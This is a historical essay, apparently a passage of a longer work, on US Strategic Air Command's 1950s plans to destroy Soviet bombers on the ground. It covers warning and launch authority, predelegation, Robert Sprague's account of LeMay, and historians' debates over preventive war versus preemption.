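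LeMay was asking for money, and his forecast was high. The later estimate puts the whole Soviet stockpile in 1952 at 50 bombs, close to the bottom of the range he thought the Soviet Union could deliver. But his conclusion was sounder than his forecast, because SAC kept its aircraft on fewer than fifteen bases in 1950, and a few dozen bombs would have been more than enough in a surprise attack.

### How blunting came first

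By 28 January 1954, when LeMay lectured at the National War College in Washington, SAC's mission had three parts. LeMay (1954), in *The Strategic Air Command*, defined them as follows:

- **Blunting**: destroying the Soviet atomic force on the ground.
- **Retardation**: preventing Soviet armies from massing and advancing, above all into Western Europe.
- **Destruction**: systematically destroying the resources that kept the Soviet Union at war.

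The Joint Chiefs had given blunting the highest priority, and LeMay called it SAC's most difficult task. But most of the targets were still destruction targets, as they had been under Offtackle, and the regional commanders were still choosing the retardation targets. Blunting came first in time, but LeMay said SAC was prepared to attack all three kinds of target simultaneously, so the new priority did not mean sparing the cities while the bombers attacked airfields.

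A Marine colonel in the audience asked how likely the blunting attack was to succeed. LeMay replied that, according to the rule book, an air force must fight and win the air battle before doing anything else. When he took over SAC, about five years earlier, he could ignore that rule and attack Soviet industry first, because the Soviet Union had no atomic bomb and not much to deliver one with. Now it had both bombs and bombers, and the danger grew with its stockpile, so SAC had to follow the rule again.

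American fighters could meet the Soviet bombers over North America, or SAC could destroy them on their own airfields. LeMay thought the airfields offered by far the better chance. Earlier in his lecture, he had argued that no existing air defence could stop a determined and well-planned bombing attack. He was talking about Soviet defences, but if he was right, American fighters could not be relied on to stop Soviet bombers either.

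He admitted that he did not know how SAC would do the job. Its intelligence was "pretty sorry" on the questions that mattered most to him. But he foresaw a time when SAC would bomb every airfield in the Soviet Union, which he estimated at about 600, in its opening attack.

The number of airfields determines how many bombs an attacker needs. A few hundred bombers can easily scatter over several hundred airfields, and an attacker who does not know which ones they are using must hit them all. At one bomb each, 600 airfields would have taken more than half of the American stockpile of 1953. LeMay expected the United States to have enough bombs for such an attack long before the Soviet Union did. In 1954, he said, Soviet commanders could not put many weapons on American air bases and still have any left to hit industry.

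### What a surprise attack would have destroyed

LeMay told the War College that half of SAC's force could take off with two hours' notice and circle at points away from its bases, and that 80 to 90 percent could get away with five to six hours' notice. SAC had tested this at night and at weekends. He did not believe that the Soviet Union could destroy SAC on the ground, and said he could not picture a complete surprise.

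His argument for this was partly geometrical. If all the Soviet bombers crossed the American radar line at the same moment, they would reach the coastal bases first and the inland ones perhaps two hours later, so the inland crews would have time to leave. If the Soviet commanders instead wanted every bomb to fall at once, the bombers with the farthest to go would have to cross the line early, and radar would reveal the attack.

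According to the same lecture, however, SAC had more than doubled its aircraft since 1950 but added only about 60 percent more bases. One base held 90 medium bombers and 40 tankers, which LeMay thought was far too many. He could not yet spread them out because he did not have enough people to maintain them at more bases.

RAND, the Air Force's main outside research organisation, was much more worried. The Air Staff had asked how the bomber force would fare under atomic attack. RAND began work in the summer of 1951, sped it up in 1952 at Vandenberg's request and briefed its findings widely in the Air Force. *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954), usually known as R-266, set out the full analysis in April 1954.

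The analysis started from the force and bases that the Air Force had been planning for 1956. The force would have about 1,600 B-47 bombers and reconnaissance aircraft, some 300 B-36s and 720 tankers. In peacetime, most of these aircraft would sit on 30 bases in the United States. When war began, nearly all the combat-ready B-47s would move to about 70 overseas bases, because they could attack targets only up to 1,750 nautical miles away without refuelling. The home bases were between 3,300 and more than 6,000 nautical miles from the Soviet industrial heartland.

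Previous studies of bases had mostly compared costs and distances. Wohlstetter and his colleagues also assumed that Soviet bombers would attack SAC while it was trying to carry out its mission. On that assumption, the planned system was extremely vulnerable. An attack well within Soviet means could hit a sizeable part of the force at home before it left. The aircraft overseas were in even more danger because they were closer to Soviet airfields. Wohlstetter and his colleagues expected most of the force to be seriously damaged on the ground.

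Extra defences at the overseas bases would help, but less and less as the Soviet Union got more and better weapons. Abandoning those bases and refuelling the bombers in the air would make the bombers safer, but it would cost so much that SAC would have far fewer of them. The RAND team preferred to keep the bombers in the United States and use overseas airfields only for brief refuelling stops. This plan would still require earlier radar warning and faster evacuation at home.

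LeMay and RAND differed partly because they were describing different times and places. LeMay was talking about bases in the United States in early 1954, with at least a few hours' warning. RAND was looking at 1956, when the Soviet Union would have more bombers, and was mostly concerned with aircraft overseas. LeMay himself told the War College that SAC would come to depend less on advance bases because they were more vulnerable. RAND's result is a calculation about a hypothetical war and depends on its assumptions about Soviet forces. But LeMay's optimism depended on crews always getting hours of warning, and even by his figures, a two-hour warning would have left half of SAC on the ground.

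### Why going first was worth so much

A warning that gave SAC enough time to save its own bombers did not give it enough time to catch Soviet bombers on the ground, because that took longer.

SAC could get most of its aircraft off the ground in five or six hours, but an attack took much longer. LeMay said the first squadrons would move to their forward bases within 12 to 24 hours after the Joint Chiefs ordered the war plan into effect. The bombs had to come from storage sites controlled by the Atomic Energy Commission. In Exercise Prophecy, a rehearsal in May 1953, a request from the allied commander in Europe took more than six hours to reach Air Force headquarters as an approved order, including two hours set aside for a simulated presidential decision. Transport aircraft then took nearly 24 hours to fly dummy bombs to England. A second strike reached its targets 61 hours after the request.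 LeMay thought faster transports could shorten the delay.

Even an instant decision would not have helped much. At its cruising speed of 425 knots, a B-47 needed about eight hours to cover 3,300 nautical miles and about fourteen to cover 6,000. If a loaded B-47 had left the United States the moment radar detected Soviet bombers four hours away, and had found tankers waiting along its route, its bomb would still have landed at least four hours after the Soviet ones. SAC kept one B-47 wing much closer, in Britain, but those aircraft too would have reached the Soviet airfields many hours after the attacking bombers had left.

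SAC could use tactical warning to save itself, but it needed strategic warning, probably at least a day of it, to blunt a Soviet attack.

A simple model shows what the difference was worth. Let B be the number of enemy bombers, g the share of them still on the ground when the attacker's bombs arrive, and k the share of those grounded bombers that the bombs destroy. The number that survive is

B × (1 − g × k).

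Suppose each side has 100 bombers and an attack on an airfield destroys 80 percent of the aircraft parked there. (All figures here are invented.) If the United States strikes first, it catches 90 of the Soviet bombers on the ground and destroys 72 of them, so 28 survive. If the Soviet Union strikes first, 90 of its bombers are already in the air. The United States can then destroy only eight of the ten left behind, so 92 survive.

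| What happens (invented figures) | American bombers able to attack | Soviet bombers able to attack |
|---|---|---|
| The United States strikes first | 100 | 28 |
| The Soviet Union strikes first, and radar warning gets 70 American bombers away | 76 | 92 |
| The Soviet Union strikes first with complete surprise | 28 | at least 92 |

Radar and quick take-offs recover most of what SAC would lose by waiting, since 76 of its bombers survive instead of 28. They do not reduce the number of Soviet bombers heading for the United States (right-hand column), which is more than 90 with or without these measures.

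How much this matters depends on SAC's mission. If the mission is to destroy cities in retaliation, 76 bombers may well be enough, and a commander whose force can survive an attack can wait, because the cities will still be there. But if the most urgent task is to destroy the enemy's bombers, waiting means sending crews to bomb empty runways. The priority on blunting therefore gave SAC a reason to strike first that better protection for its own aircraft could reduce but not remove.

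The model assumes that the attack takes Soviet crews by surprise, but LeMay had given a reason to doubt this. He explained that inland American bases would have time to react after Soviet bombers crossed the radar line, and said he believed the Russians could do the same. In his ideal attack, SAC's leading aircraft would reach the edge of Soviet territory on every side at once and bomb their way inward for two hours. If Soviet crews were as quick as his own, half of the bombers at the most distant airfields could be gone by the time SAC arrived. If only half were still on the ground, 60 out of 100 would survive the American first strike in the example, instead of 28.

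### How well blunting would have worked

Two assessments from 1954 and 1955 give some idea of the attack SAC had in mind. On 15 March 1954, SAC briefed officers from all the services at its headquarters in Omaha, and a Navy captain who attended wrote a memorandum about it three days later (Moore (1954), in *Briefing Given to the Representatives of all Services at SAC Headquarters*). The memorandum is remembered mainly for saying that virtually all of Russia would be "a smoking, radiating ruin at the end of two hours".

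According to a summary in the online document collection *Cold War/World War III (1945-1992)*, SAC's list contained 1,700 aiming points, and the plan used 150 B-36s and 585 B-47s. Some of these figures probably reflected what SAC hoped to have, since LeMay had counted only 351 B-47s in January and the United States had about 1,700 bombs for all purposes in 1954. The two hours covered the time from the border to the last target, but not the days that SAC might need to get its aircraft into position.

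The Weapons Systems Evaluation Group, which did technical studies for the Joint Chiefs, produced a more searching assessment. The Chiefs asked it to work out the combined effect of every planned atomic attack on the Soviet bloc as of 1 July 1955, but told it not to consider whether the attacks were feasible. The analysts therefore had to assume that every American bomb reached its release point, allowing for losses only where these would seriously delay the campaign. According to the group's *Briefing of WSEG Report No. 12*, an officer who presented the results to Radford called this the study's most unrealistic assumption.

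The attacks were expected to cause 77 million casualties in the Soviet bloc, including 60 million deaths. They would hit 118 of the 134 major Soviet cities and kill at least three-quarters of the people in them. The analysts asked a group of leading social scientists whether losses on this scale would break the Soviet will to fight, and learned that nobody had any basis for an estimate.

Even if US bombing had destroyed Soviet industry, Soviet forces might have fought on for four to seven months with the equipment and supplies they already had, provided they could still distribute them. Bombing industry therefore could not protect the United States from Soviet bombers, which needed only one flight to attack it.

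The plan was weakest against airfields. The target list had grown from LeMay's 600 airfields to 645 across the Soviet bloc, but it left out about 320 emergency airfields. Even if fallout closed a quarter of those for a time, Soviet bombers would still have at least 240 where they could shelter.

Soviet aircraft also greatly outnumbered Soviet bombs. The analysts credited the Soviet Union with about 1,530 medium bombers, 3,570 light bombers and 284 atomic weapons, or roughly eighteen aircraft for every bomb. They supposed that only 5 percent of the aircraft survived, which they considered improbably low. The survivors, about 76 medium and 178 light bombers, could still carry 75 bombs to the United States and 85 percent of the rest to US allies and overseas bases, or close to one bomb per aircraft. Destroying 95 percent of the bombers would thus have reduced the number of bombs the Soviet Union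 could carry by only about a tenth, from 284 to some 250.

This calculation covered only physical capacity, and in practice the Soviet Union would probably have managed less. The surviving aircraft would have needed crews, orders, usable runways and bombs that had also escaped the attack. The analysts could not yet estimate how far the offensive would disrupt Soviet command, which a separate team was still studying. But they also assumed that every American bomber would get through, which made the attack look more effective than it would have been. If the later estimate of 200 Soviet bombs in 1955 is more accurate, the Soviet Union had even more aircraft per bomb, at least by the analysts' count of aircraft.

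The study also showed that a small number of early Soviet strikes could decide the air battle in Central Europe. If Soviet bombers hit allied airfields there with 50 atomic weapons, the allies would have a better than even chance of winning, but with 75 they would probably lose. Allied air forces would have to be on alert before the attack to have any chance.

The Weapons Systems Evaluation Group concluded that planners could not have high confidence that the planned offensive would neutralise the Soviet atomic force. The most basic problem was timing, because the Soviet Union had more than enough aircraft to carry all its bombs to the United States in a single strike, using one-way flights. If those aircraft left before American bombs fell, the offensive might hardly reduce the damage.

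To be reasonably sure of destroying all the known Soviet operating and staging bases, the United States would need about twice as many bombs for airfields as it had assigned. Even with that many, the officer told Radford, it could not stop a Soviet strike "unless we hit first". With the existing allocation, he said, the Soviet Union would still be physically able to deliver atomic weapons even if the United States struck first.

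To blunt a Soviet attack, SAC had to strike first, but striking first might well not be enough. SAC could ask for more bombs to cover more airfields, and its stockpile was growing fast enough to supply them. But it also needed warning that Soviet bombers were about to leave and the president's permission to act on that warning, and it could not provide either for itself.

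## What would count as warning, and who could order the strike

To catch Soviet bombers on the ground, the United States would have needed a sign that they were about to leave. Someone would have had to judge whether the sign meant war, and the president would then have had to order the attack, probably at least a day before the bombers took off. The government put great effort into radar in the 1950s, but a strike of this kind depended on strategic warning, which was scarce.

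### The radar lines

American radar coverage grew slowly at first. In *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972*, a study for the Defense Department, Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues (1975) found that by 1953 the system for detecting aircraft was not much better than those of the Second World War. Advocates of an extensive warning system struggled to win support because almost everyone in the armed services thought atomic bombers mattered more than defences.

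The Korean War helped them, as did an official forecast that the Soviet Union would be able to launch a devastating attack by 1954. In October 1953, two months after the Soviet hydrogen-bomb test, the government decided to build a new system that relied on automation. It included the Distant Early Warning (DEW) Line, a chain of radars along the northern edge of the continent. The line was virtually complete by 1960, but by then the government was cutting back its defences against bombers because it expected missiles to replace them.

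Radar farther north gave SAC more time, but how much depended on the attacker's speed. Moving the first radar 1,000 nautical miles north would have added almost six hours' warning of a Tu-4 at its cruising speed, but little more than two hours' warning of a jet as fast as the American B-47.

Radar coverage also had gaps. Robert Sprague, an industrialist who helped lead a 1957 study of the country's defences, recalled almost thirty years later that the radars of the time were weak at very high and very low altitudes (*War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Robert Sprague, 1986*, American Archive of Public Broadcasting).

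Official planners did not assume they would get any earlier warning than this. In a 1956 paper, the Joint Chiefs of Staff described a war that began with "strategic surprise". In this scenario, Soviet aircraft crossed the warning lines simultaneously at night and tried to disable American nuclear forces before they could respond. The entire nuclear exchange lasted 14 hours.

### Signs that an attack was coming

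The intelligence agencies were responsible for strategic warning. An interagency Watch Committee met regularly to review signs of Soviet preparations. From 1954, the National Indications Center, a small staff in the Pentagon, gathered evidence for the committee.

SAC's own preparations suggest that, besides bombers gathering at the northern airfields, analysts could hope to notice fuel deliveries there or special transports leaving a bomb store.

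They could see very little of this in the early 1950s. Sprague said the CIA had no success getting behind the Iron Curtain until the U-2, a spy plane that could take photographs from above 70,000 feet, where Soviet missiles could not yet reach it. U-2s flew over the Soviet Union for about four years from 1956. SAC also flew its own listening aircraft along the Soviet borders and sent some across them.

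U-2 photographs were more useful for finding airfields than for timing an attack. They showed where the bombers were when the plane passed overhead, but the pilot had to bring the film home before anyone could study it, and the next flight over the same place might be weeks away. Even a clear photograph of crews loading bombs could not show whether the crews had orders to drop them.

Soviet planners could also have made their preparations harder to notice by attacking with fewer aircraft. Launching the 300 aircraft that the CIA thought the Soviet Union could send in 1954 would have required a large, visible build-up. A few dozen bombers might have been enough to cripple SAC on its bases, and they could perhaps have moved north unnoticed under cover of an exercise, so the attack SAC had most reason to fear may have been one of the hardest to detect in advance.

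Officials who studied a future war usually considered attacks both with and without warning. A record of a National Security Council briefing, posted online by the advocacy group ICAAD, describes two versions of an imaginary Soviet attack in mid-1960. In one, the United States had no warning. In the other, it had full warning and had put its forces on the highest alert they could sustain. A state can use warning to prepare like this without firing first. But the council's Net Evaluation Subcommittee, which estimated the damage from a nuclear war, also produced some studies in which the United States launched first, according to the National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* (2014). The Archive is a Washington research group that obtains and publishes secret government papers.

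### When to launch

LeMay had no definite answer about when SAC should launch. In his 1954 lecture at the War College, he said that American intelligence would probably improve, but would never be good enough to tell him that a certain number of aircraft would leave a certain airfield at a certain time to attack the United States. At some point, he said, the country would have to decide. He thought that point could come anywhere between an intelligence report that the Soviet Union intended to attack and the first bomb landing on the United States. He did not know where in that range it would fall, and added, "I move when I am told."

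Each possible warning implied a very different kind of war. If SAC waited for the first bomb, it would be certain that war had begun, but the Soviet bombers would already have left. If it waited for radar to detect them, it would be slightly less certain, and nearly as many would have left. If it launched on learning that Soviet crews were loading their bombs, it might catch many of the bombers on the ground, provided that its own aircraft were in position and the loading was not a drill.

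Launching on a report of Soviet intentions would have caught the most bombers on the ground, but on the least evidence. It might also have been preventive war rather than preemption, because a government can intend to attack next year, or only if something else happens first.

### How often a good indicator would be wrong

Even a reliable-looking sign of attack would usually have been a false alarm, because attacks are rare and quiet weeks are common. Suppose that the chance of a Soviet attack in any given week is 1 in 1,000. Analysts watch for one indicator, say bombers gathering at northern airfields. It appears before 90 percent of real attacks, but exercises and mistaken reports also produce it in 5 percent of quiet weeks. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

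In 100,000 such weeks there would be 100 attacks, and the indicator would appear before 90 of them. It would also appear in 4,995 of the 99,900 weeks without an attack. Only 90 of its 5,085 appearances would come before an attack, so seeing it would raise the chance of attack from 0.1 percent to about 1.8 percent.

The general formula is

chance of attack once the indicator appears = a × h ÷ (a × h + (1 − a) × f),

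where a is the chance of attack beforehand, h is the share of attacks that the indicator precedes and f is the share of quiet weeks in which it appears anyway.

The alarm would sound two or three times a year. A government that attacked every time it sounded would be wrong about 55 times for each time it was right. The indicator would be more useful to analysts when absent, because the chance of attack in that week would then fall to about 1 in 9,500.

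For the indicator to mean even a 50 percent chance of attack, it could appear in no more than about one quiet week in 1,100, or once in 21 years. Nobody in the 1950s could have known that an indicator was that good, because the Soviet Union had not had atomic bombs long enough. The 90 percent figure was even harder to check. Analysts could count false alarms by waiting, but there had been no Soviet atomic attacks from which they could learn what came before one.

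With the same figures, two independent indicators would raise the chance of attack to 24 percent, and three would raise it to 85 percent. But indicators are rarely independent. A single large exercise can recall crews, move bombers and increase radio traffic in the same week, and an analyst who treats these as separate evidence will be far too confident.

A crisis makes an attack more likely, but it can also make false alarms more common. If the chance of attack is 5 percent because the two countries are close to war over Berlin, the same indicator raises it to 49 percent. But a frightened Soviet government might well gather its bombers as a precaution. If it did so in half of the crises in which it had no plan to attack, the indicator would raise the chance only to 9 percent. An analyst who kept using the peacetime rate of false alarms would overstate the chance of attack more than fivefold.

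A 1.8 percent chance of atomic attack is still frightening, and it would justify steps that SAC could reverse, such as recalling crews or spreading out its bombers. Later in the decade SAC also adopted what it called positive control, which let bombers take off on a warning but had them turn back unless they received a second order to attack. This made a false alarm much less serious for a force that meant to retaliate. It helped less if the force meant to strike first, because the second order still had to come before anyone could be sure that the Soviet bombers were leaving.

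### Getting the bombs and the president's approval

Truman had reserved the decision to use atomic weapons for the president, and Eisenhower kept the rule. Under *NSC 5602/1, "Basic National Security Policy"* (1956, quoted in Wellerstein 2020), the armed forces were to treat nuclear weapons as part of their ordinary arsenal but could use them only as the president authorised. The president would also decide whether to give any of that authority in advance.

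No president took part in Exercise Prophecy, which assumed that presidential approval would take two hours. The hypothetical case was also an easy one, a request for strikes on selected targets. A president who had to decide whether loaded bombers in Siberia meant war might have wanted much longer or asked for more evidence. In the exercise, the approved order took nearly another hour and a half to get from Air Force headquarters to Sandia, the base in New Mexico that notified a bomb storage site.

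The Atomic Energy Commission's custody of the bombs was a second check on the generals. LeMay said at the War College in 1954 that he would rather accept the delay this caused than fight newspaper stories about how the armed services could not be trusted with so much power.

By then the government had begun to divide custody between the commission and the armed services. Wainstein and colleagues write that officials defended civilian custody rigidly in the early years, then relaxed it "with surprising speed" as the Soviet threat grew and the military needed quicker access. According to Sprague, SAC's weapons were at its own bases by the autumn of 1957. The change saved many hours, but it also meant that a commander who wanted to attack without permission no longer needed a civilian agency to hand over the bombs.

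### Eisenhower on a month's warning

*Excerpt from the diary of Dwight D. Eisenhower (23 January 1956)* is about what an atomic war with the Soviet Union might do to the United States. As historians usually quote the entry, one case Eisenhower considered was a war that followed a month of strategic warning. He wrote that the only way to reduce American losses would be to launch a surprise attack on the Soviet Union during that month.

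Eisenhower thought such an attack nearly impossible. It would go against American traditions, and because the Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, Congress would have to meet in a highly secret session, vote for war and see the attack carried out before the session ended.

A public debate in Congress would have warned Moscow of the attack and eliminated the surprise that made it worthwhile. The more than 500 members were unlikely to keep such a secret even for a day.

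A month also gave the Soviet government time to change its mind. An American attack early in the month would have rested on a forecast of what Soviet leaders would do weeks later, which is closer to the reasoning behind preventive war. If Eisenhower had waited until the last day or two, he would have had better evidence, but SAC might not have had enough time to get its bombers into position.

At other times Eisenhower seems to have cared less about Congress. Common Dreams' *The Real Eisenhower* (2008), an opinion piece that attacks his reputation for restraint, argues that he expected to launch an all-out nuclear war without consulting Congress if the emergency was real. The two positions are compatible if he meant an attack already under way, when no president would wait for a vote. A strike on warning is a harder case, because the president would have to decide that the emergency was real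 before the enemy had attacked.

### Authority given in advance

If a Soviet bomb destroyed Washington, there might be nobody left to order retaliation. The Air Force had opened a command post in the Pentagon in 1950, and the government had set up an alternate at Fort Ritchie in Maryland. But Wainstein and colleagues found that by the end of 1953 it was increasingly doubtful that the country's leaders would survive a surprise attack.

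Eisenhower gave some commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons, a practice known as predelegation. He began in the mid-1950s with the air defence of the United States, according to the National Security Archive, and later supported broader instructions so that certain commanders could react quickly to other kinds of attack. Air defence was the easiest case to justify, because a commander with enemy bombers overhead would have only minutes to act and would be using the weapons over or near his own country.

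The wider authority took several years to work out. A draft from February 1957, *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons*, began with the wording of the 1956 policy and then described the circumstances in which the armed forces could use the weapons. It is in Wellerstein's online collection, The President and the Bomb. Eisenhower's guidelines followed on 16 May 1957. According to Burr's *Newly declassified documents from the Eisenhower and Johnson administrations*, the State and Defense Departments then spent more than two years turning them into detailed instructions, which Eisenhower approved in late 1959.

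The government kept these instructions secret until 2001. When the National Security Archive (2001) published them, it used the political scientist Peter Roman's name for the policy, "Ike's Hair Trigger". The name fits how quickly a commander could have acted, but it is misleading if it suggests that he could have struck first. *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, limited nuclear use to "circumstances of grave necessity". It also referred to using all available means "to determine if an attack has in fact occurred", which makes it a rule for retaliation. Censors have removed most of the text, including several whole pages, so the exact limits of the commander's authority are still unknown.

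Predelegation thus did little to help SAC preempt an attack, at least on paper. But it meant that someone other than the president might have to judge whether the country was at war. If a technical fault had cut a commander off from Washington and he had then received a false report of an explosion, he could have used nuclear weapons believing that he was following his orders.

### Robert Sprague's visit to Omaha

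Sprague's story about LeMay is the best-known evidence that SAC might have struck without waiting for the president. In 1957 Eisenhower asked a panel of private citizens to study civil defence. Its first director, Rowan Gaither, also chaired RAND's board. Albert Wohlstetter, whose team had produced RAND's study of air bases, persuaded Gaither that protecting SAC would deter an attack and so save more lives than shelters would. The panel widened its work to include the bombers, and Sprague and William Foster took over as its directors.

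The panel's first visit to SAC headquarters went badly. Sprague said LeMay talked to its members as if they were the Chamber of Commerce. The members complained to the White House, and Robert Cutler, the president's special assistant, arranged a second visit for four of them in mid-September.

This time LeMay had a large map of SAC's bases, marked with the number of bombers at each and how long they had needed to take off in a recent exercise. Sprague studied it and concluded that if the only warning came from radar, every bomber would still be on the ground when the Soviet bombs fell. LeMay agreed that this did not worry him. He took Sprague into a nearby room, where machines were printing messages from SAC aircraft flying around and over the Soviet Union.

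LeMay said that his own intelligence would tell him if the Soviet Union was massing its aircraft for an attack, and that he would then "knock the shit out of them before they get off the ground". Sprague objected that this was not national policy. In Sprague's account, LeMay replied, "No it's not national policy, but it's my policy."

If LeMay said this, he had become much more confident since 1954, when he doubted that he would ever learn from intelligence when an attack would come. He had better reconnaissance by 1957. But an exercise can also cause aircraft to mass at their bases, and he was proposing to treat that as sufficient warning.

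Sprague was amazed but also relieved. He feared that a single Soviet strike could destroy the whole retaliatory force, and he was glad the country had a general willing to prevent it. He said he did not report the remark in Washington, reasoning that a general who disobeys orders is a bum if he loses and a hero if he wins.

He did report the weakness that had started the conversation. Over lunch on 6 November, he told James Douglas, the secretary of the Air Force, that SAC could not retaliate if it had only tactical warning. Douglas replied that at least 168 bombers would survive. Sprague answered that those bombers would have escaped with skeleton crews, no bombs and too little fuel to reach the enemy. LeMay, who was also at the lunch, said Sprague was correct.

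The next day, after the panel had briefed the National Security Council, Sprague and Foster met Eisenhower in the Oval Office. They had asked for a private meeting because they thought the findings too dangerous to share with the sixty or seventy people at the briefing. The heads of the armed services stood along the wall. Sprague spent about fifteen minutes explaining why SAC could not retaliate after a surprise attack. Neither Eisenhower nor anyone else answered. After a minute or two of silence, with sweat running down his face, Sprague asked permission to leave and walked out.

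By his own account, Sprague told Eisenhower that the bombers were vulnerable but not how LeMay intended to deal with that vulnerability. Nothing in the account shows that Eisenhower knew of LeMay's remark, let alone approved it.

The evidence for the remark is Sprague's memory, in an interview recorded in March 1986, more than 28 years after the visit. He said he and LeMay were alone. Jerome Wiesner, a scientist and one of the four visitors, remembered a similar remark with a very different meaning. The interviewer told Sprague that Wiesner recalled LeMay saying his job was to make it possible for the president to change his mind. Sprague replied that Wiesner had not been in the room and might have been thinking of another conversation.

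Wiesner's version fits better with "I move when I am told", because in it the general keeps an option ready for the president. In Sprague's version, the general is prepared to use that option himself. Both men remembered that SAC was ready to strike first. A summary of Wiesner's interview, in GBH's *Interview with Jerome Wiesner, 1986*, mentions the discovery that the Air Force was maintaining a first-strike capability despite official policy.

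There are other reasons for caution. LeMay had handed Strategic Air Command (SAC) over to General Thomas Power at the beginning of July 1957 and become the Air Force's vice chief of staff. If the visit took place in September, LeMay no longer commanded the bombers he was talking about sending. Sprague also recalled that within a week of the Oval Office meeting, SAC had a third of its aircraft in the air around the clock. This is almost certainly wrong, because in October 1957 SAC still described having a third of the force on alert as a goal, with problems still to solve, and alert bombers normally waited on the ground.

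These errors do not show that Sprague invented the remark. People often remember a shocking sentence better than a date or a number, and Sprague admired LeMay, whom he called his "role model of a general". But his account is better evidence of what LeMay thought SAC should do than of what LeMay would have done. When asked whether LeMay could have launched an attack on his own authority, Sprague said only that LeMay had the aircraft and the missiles, and that he himself could not speak with authority about the rest.

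The interviewer also asked whether Eisenhower might have had a private understanding with LeMay. Sprague was certain he had not, because he had sat in on many of the president's meetings about continental defence and read the important papers. He may have been too certain. By 1959, according to Common Dreams, the National Security Council assumed in its policy for general war that the United States might strike first if a Soviet attack was impending.

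## How clean was the change? The documents and the historians

A government board proposed preemption in 1947, two years before the first Soviet atomic test, and Air Force officers were still promoting preventive war in 1954. These dates do not fit well with the simplest version of this history, in which American officers wanted preventive war around 1950 and had turned to preemption by about 1955. Historians also disagree about what happened, partly because they use the word "preventive" differently.

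### The Bikini report

The board that evaluated the July 1946 atomic tests at Bikini Atoll was told to consider strategy as well as damage to ships. Karl Compton, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, chaired the board, and the other members were two civilians and four senior officers. The board's text survives in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Proposed Release of an Extracted Version of the Final Report* (1947). The board believed that the atomic bomb had given surprise "supreme value" and that science was unlikely to produce any specific defence against the bomb.

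They therefore wanted Congress to pass a law that redefined aggression to include "the readying of atomic weapons against us". If another country did this, the president would have to consult the cabinet and order an atomic attack to prevent or frustrate the blow. Because only Congress can declare war, it would write these standing orders in advance, revise them from time to time and decide whether to keep them secret. Such a law would have removed the obstacle Eisenhower saw in 1956, when he thought a surprise attack would need a secret vote in Congress.

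An attack on a country readying its weapons is preemption. But the board also wrote that the discovery that certain nations were stockpiling nuclear material might "call for swift action in the national defense". A country stockpiling such material may be years from attacking anyone, so this was an argument for preventive war. The two proposals are two paragraphs apart, and the board did not distinguish between them.

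Gentile dates the report to December 1947, but the board had finished months earlier. Rear Admiral Parsons (1947) noted on 30 July, in *Final Report of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Evaluation Board*, that Truman's naval aide had received a copy. The December paper was about whether to publish an edited version. The Joint Chiefs had no military objection to publication, but they bracketed the passages on striking first as "basically of a political nature" and asked that Truman consider them before deciding.

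Compton had suggested substitute wording in case Truman cut those passages. In a sentence about what the United States should do to an enemy who "prepares an attack", he proposed changing the phrase to "attacks". The Chiefs agreed. The edit would have turned a policy of preemption into one of retaliation.

Gentile takes the brackets as a sign that the Chiefs wanted Truman to consider a new national strategy. The December paper offers little support for this, because the Chiefs asked him what the public should be allowed to read. It was the board that wanted a new policy. Compton wrote that drawing Truman's attention to the passages had already achieved part of its purpose. Gentile also thinks that James Forrestal, the secretary of defense, was hedging when he called the proposed first strike "retaliation" in a covering letter, but the board had used the same word in its recommendation.

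Officials in the State and Defense Departments objected strongly to publication, and the report stayed secret until 1975, according to the National Security Archive's *Operation Crossroads 70 Years Later* (2016). Their objections show only that the government did not want to be seen discussing a first strike, not what it thought of the idea.

### Two ideas in the same years

Others soon made similar proposals. In April 1948 Admiral Ralph Ofstie, who had served on the Bikini board, hinted in a secret memorandum that he would be willing to launch a surprise attack with bacteria if there was evidence that the Soviet Union intended to use biological weapons. That autumn Colonel Matthew Deichelmann wrote in the Air Force's professional journal that an "enlightened" public would give the country's leaders the power to act against an enemy preparing to attack. Gentile describes both cases and calls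 both men advocates of preventive war. Deichelmann's condition sounds more like preemption. Ofstie's is harder to classify, because a government can intend to use a weapon long before it is ready to use it.

Both ideas also came out of the April 1950 commanders' conference. LeMay asked the conference for reliable intelligence on Soviet intentions and a force that could hit Soviet bombers within hours. Two days after it ended, Kenney urged Vandenberg to attack as soon as possible.

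Historians used to treat Vandenberg's dismissal of Anderson later that year as the climax of preventive thinking in the Air Force. In his doctoral dissertation, *Winged Defiance*, Redman (2012) uses transcripts of later commanders' conferences and student essays from the Air War College to argue that a group of top generals instead went on promoting preventive war until 1954, when Project Control stalled at the State Department. General Nathan Twining, the Air Force chief of staff, began only then to steer the service towards strategies that supported Eisenhower's policy of massive retaliation, the threat to answer aggression with a huge nuclear attack.

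On this account, the Air Force's most elaborate plan for preventive war reached its senior commanders in May 1954, at least four months after the Joint Chiefs had made blunting the top priority for SAC. So the Air Force was still discussing preventive war when SAC was already planning the kind of attack that preemption required.

### What did change

The new order of targets is weaker evidence of a move to preemption than it seems, because a list of airfields does not show what would have set off the attack. Twining said in a February 1954 speech that the Air Force could now aim "to disarm an enemy rather than to destroy him", as Air & Space Forces Magazine records. But an attack that disarms the enemy is equally useful in a preventive war, and both Anderson and Project Control had wanted one.

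Official policy provides better evidence, because by January 1955 the government had rejected preventive war in writing but not a strike on warning.

LeMay's arguments changed too, though not from preventive war to preemptive attack. His first target changed from Soviet industry to Soviet bombers, and if Sprague's memory is accurate, he also became more confident that he could know from intelligence when to launch.

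Preventive war and preemption were therefore both being discussed by 1947. Preventive war lost most of its support after 1954, but preemption survived because the government had never ruled it out.

### Where the historians disagree

Some of the disagreement is about words. *Historical Trends on Preemption* cites two books that cover many of the same wars. In 1956 Alfred Vagts called almost all of them preventive, while Richard Tuck later called them preemptive. Gentile defines preventive war as striking an enemy that "appeared to threaten" an air attack, which covers both an enemy loading its bombs and one that might build bombs. Anyone who adopts his definition will find preventive war throughout the late 1940s and no later change to preemption, because the definition already includes preemption.

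*Historical Trends on Preemption* also describes a definition by which a situation is preemptive if both sides would do better by striking first, and preventive if only one side has a reason to want war now, regardless of how soon the enemy might attack. In 1950 the Soviet Union had too few bombs to gain from starting an atomic war, so the situation was preventive. By 1955 it had enough to threaten SAC's bases, so either side might have gained by striking first. By this definition, the shift in the early 1950s was real even if American officers' views did not change.

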